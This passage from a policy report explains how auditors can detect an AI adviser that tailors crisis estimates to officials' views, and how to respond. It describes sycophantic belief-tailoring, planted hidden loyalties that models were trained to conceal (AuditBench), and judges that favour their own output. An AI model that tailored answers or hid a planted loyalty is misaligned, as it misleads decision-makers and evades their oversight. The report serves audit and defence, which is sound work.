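The shortcut can miss differences that a pairwise check would find. If auditors tolerate 10 points either side of the identity-blind answer, one official's answer can be 8 points above it and another's 8 points below, and both pass although they are 16 points apart. The same can happen when each answer omits a different fact. Auditors can reduce the risk by comparing the highest and lowest answers and by running the group test for hawks and doves. A committee of six has only 15 pairs, so auditors may as well check them all.

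### False alarms from many comparisons

Testing 200 officials one by one produces false alarms even when the adviser is honest. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about ten would appear by chance to have received tailored answers. If auditors tested all 19,900 pairs, they could expect nearly a thousand false alarms.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 200 officials, a p-value would have to be 0.00025 or lower to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but it misses many real cases.

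The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Barmettler applied to 30 tests, is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged cases. Auditors sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 1 × 0.05/200, the second with 2 × 0.05/200, and so on. They then flag every case up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its limit. Suppose the four smallest values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.003, and the rest are much larger. The limits for these four are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001, so the method flags three officials. Bonferroni would flag only the first.

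Either method requires enough replays to reach such small p-values. With seven runs of each version, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003, so no official's result could meet the first limit of 0.00025. With eight runs of each, the smallest is 1 in 12,870. If all the comparisons use the same identity-blind answers, auditors should repeat those especially often, because a set that is low by chance would make many officials appear to have received inflated estimates.

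Auditors also create false alarms when they try several measures and report only the most striking result. They should choose the main questions, how large a shift matters and the statistical test before they see which official received which answer.

### Whether a model can judge the differences

An audit of 200 officials can involve thousands of pairs of claims, too many for people with the right clearance to read. Auditors will probably use a language model as a judge, and they need to know how often it is wrong.

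Simple agreement with human reviewers is a poor guide. If 90% of claim pairs really do agree, a judge that marks every pair as agreeing will be right 90% of the time and find no contradictions at all. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

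Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges in about 541,000 judgements. On a standard test in which judges choose the better of two answers, 85% agreement with people corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. On a harder test with objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Doing well on one test did not guarantee doing well on another. Llama 3.3, for example, fell from fifth place to 20th. A department should therefore test its judge on claims like those in its own audit.

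Repeating a judgement does not show that it is correct. Two of the models almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured answers in one position. One, Qwen 3 8B, picked the same position about 69% of the time, although it saw every pair in both orders. Auditors should present each pair in both orders and send conflicting verdicts to a person.

With clear instructions, a language model can come close to human reliability as a judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model checked 90 chatbot responses for specific kinds of bad behaviour. The model agreed with the people 87% of the time (κ = 0.71), and the people agreed with each other 89% of the time (κ = 0.76). Metropolitansky and Larson checked whether 80 extracted claims followed from their source texts. A general language model disagreed with them on five claims, while a smaller model trained specifically to judge whether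 one text implies another disagreed on 12 or 32, depending on its setup.

Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when contradictions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claim pairs contradict each other, and the judge catches 90% of contradictions but wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs. It flags 18 real contradictions and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms are correct. A person has to read the flagged pairs before anyone acts on them.

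Auditors can still estimate the overall rate of contradictions, because they can measure the judge's errors on a sample that people have checked. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into its estimates. In the simplest version of this correction, auditors subtract the false-alarm rate from the share of flagged pairs and divide by the difference between the two rates:

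(0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%.

This matches the true rate of 20 in 1,000. The correction depends on measuring the error rates accurately. Because contradictions are this rare, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate would change the result a lot.

If the judge's errors are unrelated to officials' beliefs, they mostly make tailoring harder to detect. Errors that differ between hawks and doves are more serious, because they can hide real tailoring or make it appear where there is none. The checked sample should therefore include answers to both groups, and auditors should compare the judge's error rates between them.

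The adviser's own model is a particularly poor choice of judge. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) lists self-enhancement, a model's tendency to favour its own output, among the documented faults of AI judges. That evidence mainly concerns ratings of quality, so it does not establish that a model would overlook contradictions between its own answers. But if the model left the president's pledge out of its answer to the hawk because it treated the pledge as unimportant, it might judge the omission unimportant too. If someone had trained the model to favour a particular actor, that training could also affect its verdicts.

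A judge from another developer reduces these risks, though it may share some of the adviser's errors. Using two judges, as Timoneda did, shows whether the results depend on either one. Auditors barely need a judge to compare the adviser's estimates of the odds that the rival backs down. They can ask the adviser to state each estimate in a fixed format, then use ordinary software to extract the numbers and subtract them.

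## Interpreting the result and acting on it

Suppose the audit confirms that the adviser gave hawks an estimate of about 65% and doves about 20%, and replays show that the estimate changes when auditors swap the notes on an official's views. The committee then knows that the adviser tailored its answers to officials' beliefs, but not why. The model may have learned to please its users, it may be following a line that somebody added to the system prompt, or somebody may have trained it to serve an outside interest. The remedy depends on the cause. Staff can delete an instruction in a minute, but sycophancy calls for a different model or set-up, and a planted loyalty calls for a counterintelligence investigation.

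### Tracing belief-tailoring to its cause

Auditors can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time and repeating the replay.

| Change | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove stored memory and the user's profile | The gap closes | The adviser was responding to saved details about the official |
| Remove the system prompt | The gap closes | An instruction from the ministry or the platform's operator |
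| Ask about unrelated subjects | The gap appears on most of them | Learned sycophancy |
| Replace the rival with a similar state | The gap closes | Something specific to the rival, possibly a planted loyalty |
| Use the developer's public copy of the same model | The gap closes | A difference in the government version |

Saved details are a sensible place to start, because staff can easily switch them off and models are known to respond to them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often 14 models agreed with users they should have corrected. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised that rate by about 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different person made little difference.

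Removing an official's notes also shortens the prompt, which could change the answer by itself. Auditors can control for this by replacing the notes with neutral text. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) used a 136-word description of Washington DC. Reversing the notes is a stronger test. When Wang, Wu and colleagues reversed the preference in users' profiles from A to B in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), 94.8% of the answers switched sides.

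If the gap remains without memory, profile or system prompt, the cue is probably in the conversation. Fu and colleagues wrote opinionated passages that gave no hint of the writer's job, religion or region. Auditors could replace the official's own words with a passage like this to see whether the opinion alone changes the estimate.

A sycophantic model should adapt to its reader on many subjects, including some no foreign power cares about, while a planted loyalty should show mainly where the favoured party has something to gain. Swapping in a similar state helps distinguish the two, and is a kind of matched control that *a research agenda for secret loyalties* also calls for. Even a clear result would not establish intent. The agenda notes that in July 2025 Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some sensitive political questions, behaviour its developer called unintended.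 Logs of who edited the system prompt or handled the training data are better evidence of intent than the answers.

Sycophancy can also come from well-meant instructions to the people or software that grade a model during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading guides for qualities such as supportiveness, and the supportiveness guide rewarded answers that "validate their views". After training with 20 such guides, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training with guides that rewarded the opposite qualities. The researchers chose the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to increase sycophancy, so the experiment shows that such guides can do this but not how often they do.

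Asking the adviser whether it has a hidden loyalty is unlikely to help. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, even with ten guesses each time. With the best additional tool, it succeeded in 58%. Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in ordinary answers.

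In one planted behaviour that closely resembles targeted tailoring, the models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this by chatting. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. Auditors could use the same method on an adviser and check whether its invented users tend to come from a particular ministry.

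A search that finds nothing is only mildly reassuring. If auditors thought there was a 10% chance of a planted behaviour, and their search would find one 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 4%. To lower it further, they need the developer's help. Anthropic reports that in the earlier experiment with a hidden goal, the successful teams found the few training documents that revealed it. A government should therefore include access to training data in its contract, before it has any reason to suspect the vendor.

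### When the differences do not follow beliefs

If hawks and doves alike received both high and low figures, and the spread is wider than random sampling would explain, auditors should look for a technical cause. They should be able to tell from the logs whether the officials had different model versions, vendors or documents, and can confirm the cause by repeating the questions with that difference removed.

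Whatever the cause, members given figures of 65% and 20% will argue from different numbers, so the committee should circulate a single answer while technical staff look for the fault. Auditors also need replays before concluding that beliefs made no difference, because six answers are too few to rule out tailoring.

### What a clean result leaves open

Now suppose the adviser tells all six officials 65% when the best estimate is 40%. The comparison shows no difference between the answers, yet all six officials vote for the escort when an honest answer would have led them to vote against it. A uniform slant can therefore do more damage than tailoring, which left the committee split. One of the behaviours in *AuditBench* was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which could slant every official's answer in the same way.

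Only evidence from outside the model can expose such a slant. Analysts can estimate the odds from the original reports without using the model. Auditors can also check the adviser's record on similar questions whose outcomes are known. If it gave each of 50 separate events about a 65% chance, about 32 or 33 should have happened. If only 20 did, chance is a very poor explanation. The events must have occurred after the model's training ended, and web search must be off, because otherwise the model may have had access to the outcomes. A good record on trade disputes would also be little evidence of accuracy on naval blockades.

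Every answer may also leave out the same option. Wang and colleagues drew up lists of useful suggestions for people seeking advice. GPT-5.4-mini included 86.5% of them without a profile of the user and 46.9% with one. If the adviser describes every committee member as security-minded, it may not mention a negotiated inspection of the merchant ships to any of them. Comparing the answers with each other would not reveal the omission. Staff would find it by checking the answers against a list of options they wrote before consulting the adviser.

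When only one official asks a question, such as the finance minister asking what the blockade will do to insurance costs, auditors have no second answer to compare with the one she received. They can get one by resubmitting her question with her details removed or reversed. This tests whether the adviser tailored its answer to her. To check whether the figure is right, they could get an independent quote from an insurer.

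The comparison may also come too late, so each official could write down, before voting, the estimate they are relying on and what they understand the plan to be. This takes a minute and needs no access to anyone's conversations. In the escort case, it would expose both the split between the 65% and 20% estimates and the disagreement about whether the ships may fire.

### Responding during a crisis

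Suppose staff discover at noon that the AI adviser has told officials different things, and the committee is due to vote at six. The order of their next steps matters, partly because some steps destroy evidence.

1. Preserve the records. Staff copy the conversations, memory notes, retrieved documents and settings, and ask the vendor to keep the model version running. Switching off memory first could erase the notes that caused the problem.
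2. Tell the affected officials together, in the same words. If staff told them one at a time, each would again have a private version of events, and the first to hear could use it against the others. The notice should give both figures and admit that the cause is still unknown.
3. Put one shared question to the adviser and circulate one answer. A member of staff asks from a new account with no information about any official, repeats the question about 20 times, and sends everyone the average and the range. This gives the committee a common text within the hour, though only a provisional one.
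4. Switch off memory and personalisation for every official, and have them start new conversations. Otherwise their follow-up questions could pull the answers apart again.
5. Check the estimate against a source that does not use the model, such as analysts working from the original reports. The shared answer removes the disagreement but may still be wrong.
6. Reopen decisions that rested on the divergent versions. Officials should reconsider any decision on which a corrected estimate, or a corrected description of the plan, could have changed someone's vote.

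Switching off personalisation reduces sycophancy without eliminating it. Even with no information about the user, the models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.2% to 47.9%. Telling the adviser to think about whether it needs the personal details helps much less than removing them. When Wang and colleagues tried this, GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 when it had no personal details.

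If the independent check isn't ready by six, the committee can postpone the vote or choose the option easier to reverse. If the escort has already sailed, it can wait outside the strait. Officials who reconsider should write out their reasons again, starting from the shared answer, because the arguments that came with the old figure will still feel convincing.

Corrections often fail to reach everyone who relied on the original. According to the Iraq Inquiry, MI6 withdrew two reports on Iraqi weapons in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the chain of sources. MI6's chief told Parliament's intelligence committee that month, according to a letter from his office, but the committee's published report in September did not mention it. Nobody told the separate Hutton inquiry either, as a minister acknowledged in the UK Parliament (2004), explaining that Lord Hutton's remit did not cover the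 reliability of the intelligence. Each omission may have had a defensible reason, but people kept discussing the reports without knowing that MI6 had withdrawn them. Staff responding to tailored advice should therefore trace who received each answer second-hand, including aides and other committees.

### Who should have the authority

The steps need different levels of authority. A duty officer should be able to copy records and switch off personalisation at once, because both actions take little effort and the second is easy to undo. Only the committee or the head of government should be able to reopen a decision. Otherwise an audit unit could overturn a vote by declaring the advice faulty.

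The notice to officials is best sent by someone aligned with neither side, probably the committee's secretary. British reforms after the Iraq war offer some models. Lord Butler, who reviewed the intelligence in 2004, wanted the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee to be someone "demonstrably beyond influence, and thus probably in his last post". The UK government's response, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), accepted this. It also announced a standing team to challenge that committee's assessments, and a full-time senior officer at MI6 to oversee the quality of its reporting. A similar team could examine adviser models, with a confidential channel for staff who think their superiors are suppressing a finding.

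Disclosure can deepen the split between hawks and doves. A hawk who learns that the doves received 20% may decide that someone fed them false figures and that her own 65% was genuine, while the doves may think the reverse. An outside power could exploit this by leaking a few mismatched answers, real or forged, to persuade ministers that a colleague had tampered with the system.

Staff can limit the damage by stating in the notice that the adviser tailored its answers to both camps and that neither figure is reliable. The notice should not name who received which answer, though members of a six-person committee will probably guess. It should also avoid words such as "attack" until there is evidence of intent. Each camp could nominate an analyst to watch the replays, so that neither has to rely on the other's account of the result. A gap of 45 points that persists across several runs is enough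 to justify an announcement, but staff should confirm a modest gap with repeated runs before announcing it, because a false alarm would reduce trust that they may need later.

### An answer of record

A committee can prevent much of this by basing each joint decision on one written answer. The secretary agrees the question with members from both sides, puts it to the adviser without personal details, and has analysts check the reply. The written answer gives the estimate, the main reasons on each side, the risks, the sources, the model version and the date. Officials may still consult the adviser privately. If a private answer changes a core claim, they take it to the secretary, who either corrects the written answer for everyone or explains why not.

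Butler's criticisms of British decision-making on Iraq support this approach. In *A systems failure at the heart of government*, Hennessy quotes his finding that officials wrote excellent papers that the Cabinet never discussed. Without papers in advance, ministers outside the small circle directly involved found it much harder to contribute. Butler concluded that such informality risked reducing "the scope for informed collective political judgement" (reprinted in Gresham College's *The Gresham Cabinet Reader*). Private conversations with an AI adviser could bring back the same informality, even if every minister arrives well briefed.

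Everyone who relies on an answer of record shares its mistakes. The British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons was a single written text, and the Butler Review found that it relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified. A shared text makes an error easier to find and correct, but someone still has to look for it. For important decisions, the answer of record should include an estimate made without the model and a short argument against its conclusion.

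Routine replays complement the document by testing the answers officials get outside it. They should cover the main questions behind any joint decision. Auditors should publish clean results within government too, along with the smallest shift the test could have detected, so that nobody takes a clean result as proof that the answers didn't differ.

### Writing the content before the model knows who is asking

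Another safeguard is to generate the substance of an answer before the model receives any information about the reader. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, developed a way to do this without retraining the model. It has three stages:

1. Software finds any description of the user in the question, such as "I am a high school student", and a language model judges whether the correct answer depends on it.
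2. A model removes the irrelevant descriptions and answers the neutral question.
3. If the user would benefit, a model adjusts the style for them. A check then compares the new version with the neutral answer, and the user gets the neutral answer if the meaning has changed.

The approach rests on an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Llama 3.3's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 86–87% whichever identity the user claimed, while the accuracy of the model's written answers varied by up to 3.8 percentage points. This suggests that identity affects what the model writes more than its internal representation of what is true, so changing the input may be enough.

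The first two stages were tested on three open models, with 18 identities covering education, religion, race, employment, age and gender. Bias was measured as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean for all identities. The tests also included a simple instruction to the model to ignore who was asking.

| Test | Change in bias with an instruction | Change in bias with identity removed |
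|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −11% | −77% |
| Difficult general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | −73% | −89% |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | −10% | −73% |
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | +32% | −57% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 77% compared with ordinary prompting and 45% compared with the instruction. These averages depend on the weighting, and if each of the 12 combinations of model and test counts equally, the published scores imply reductions of about 69% and 64%. Quality did not suffer. On all four tests, Llama scored within 0.3 points of what it scored when the prompt had never mentioned an identity.

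The improvement is consistent, but in 10 of the 12 combinations the original bias was less than one point, far smaller than a 45-point gap between hawks and doves. The study tested only identities that users stated outright, not opinions, writing style or earlier conversation, which are the cues an adviser would most often get from a minister. It also included no large commercial system.

A government version would have to remove the official's beliefs while keeping the evidence. Suppose a hawk writes, "I've always thought they would fold, and this fuel report proves it. Will they back down?" The first stage might turn this into "What is the chance that the rival backs down if the escort sails? Take the attached fuel report into account." The adviser would then produce the estimate in a separate conversation, using only documents the official is allowed to see. Rewriting can remove important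 details, as it did in the study when it cut "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. The adviser should therefore show the official the rewritten question so that she can object.

### What the safeguards cost

Officials would lose some convenience, because an adviser without memory can't recall last week's draft, and a neutral answer may spend a paragraph on something the reader already knows. The loss in quality may be smaller than it seems. When Wang and colleagues asked people to rate personalised answers, large changes in the models' behaviour did not lead to similarly large changes in how useful people found the answers. However, the study was small and included no ministers preparing for a vote. A reasonable compromise is to leave memory on for speeches and routine drafting, and turn it off for any question that informs a joint decision.

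Secrecy is harder to reconcile with a shared answer. If only three of the six officials may read an intercept, the committee can either base the document on what all six may see, or give those three an annex that changes the odds. The first option leaves out useful intelligence, and the second means the officials again have two different estimates. Butler thought British agencies had divided information too strictly, and that it was wrong to withhold an important report from defence experts who could have judged its credibility. In response, the agencies agreed a procedure for widening access to sensitive reports when necessary. A committee could use a similar procedure to clear all its members for the few items that would change the estimate most.

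If the safeguards are slow or intrusive, officials will turn to personal accounts. Those accounts leave no government record and may draw on years of memory, so they could make tailoring both more likely and harder to detect. The committee has nine possible pairings of a hawk with a dove, but auditors can compare only four if one official from each side moves to a private tool. A ban would be difficult to enforce against ministers, so the official route has to be nearly as quick as the private one. The committee could also ask members to say when a figure they cite came from another AI tool, and promise not to penalise them for disclosing it.
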